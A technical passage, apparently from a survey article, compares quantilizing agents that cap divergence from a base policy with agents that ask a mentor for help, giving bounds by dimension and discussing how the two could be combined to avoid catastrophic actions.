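Both guarantees weaken quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. The figures below are for a million rounds and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

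| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Lost reward, 2025 (same rate for questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks about most decisions and the guarantee still means little. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and they consider reliable detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

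### Combining the cap with a mentor

The two approaches conflict most directly over exploration. The quantilising agent of 2017 tries every state, which would be fatal if even one were a trap. Kosoy's quantilal policy doesn't have this problem, because the designer already knows where each action leads.

The agent that asks for help also has a different aim from a quantilizer. It ignores the reward and tries to match the mentor, while a quantilizer uses a proxy reward to do better than its base. A quantilizer can't do better if its base is the kind of mentor that Plaut and his co-authors assume, who always takes the same action in the same situation. The base then puts all its probability on one action, so the only smooth policy is to copy it. An agent that combines the two approaches needs a mentor whose choices vary, or several mentors.

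With such mentors, the agent could quantilize in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. The cap limits the damage from a wrong proxy, and asking covers the situations where an imitation of people is least reliable. A 2019 method by Kosoy comes close to this. According to Plaut and colleagues, its agent can eventually do as well as the best policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent doesn't need a cap, because every action the mentor might take is safe. If the mentor occasionally makes dangerous mistakes, a cap would help by stopping the agent from making them much more often than the mentor does.

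Asking the mentor can also help enforce a cap on a whole plan. Once the agent has used up its allowance, it can leave the remaining decisions to the mentor, whose choices have a density ratio of 1. On long tasks the mentor would have to supervise constantly, unless the agent can imitate the mentor well enough in familiar situations to ask only in unfamiliar ones.
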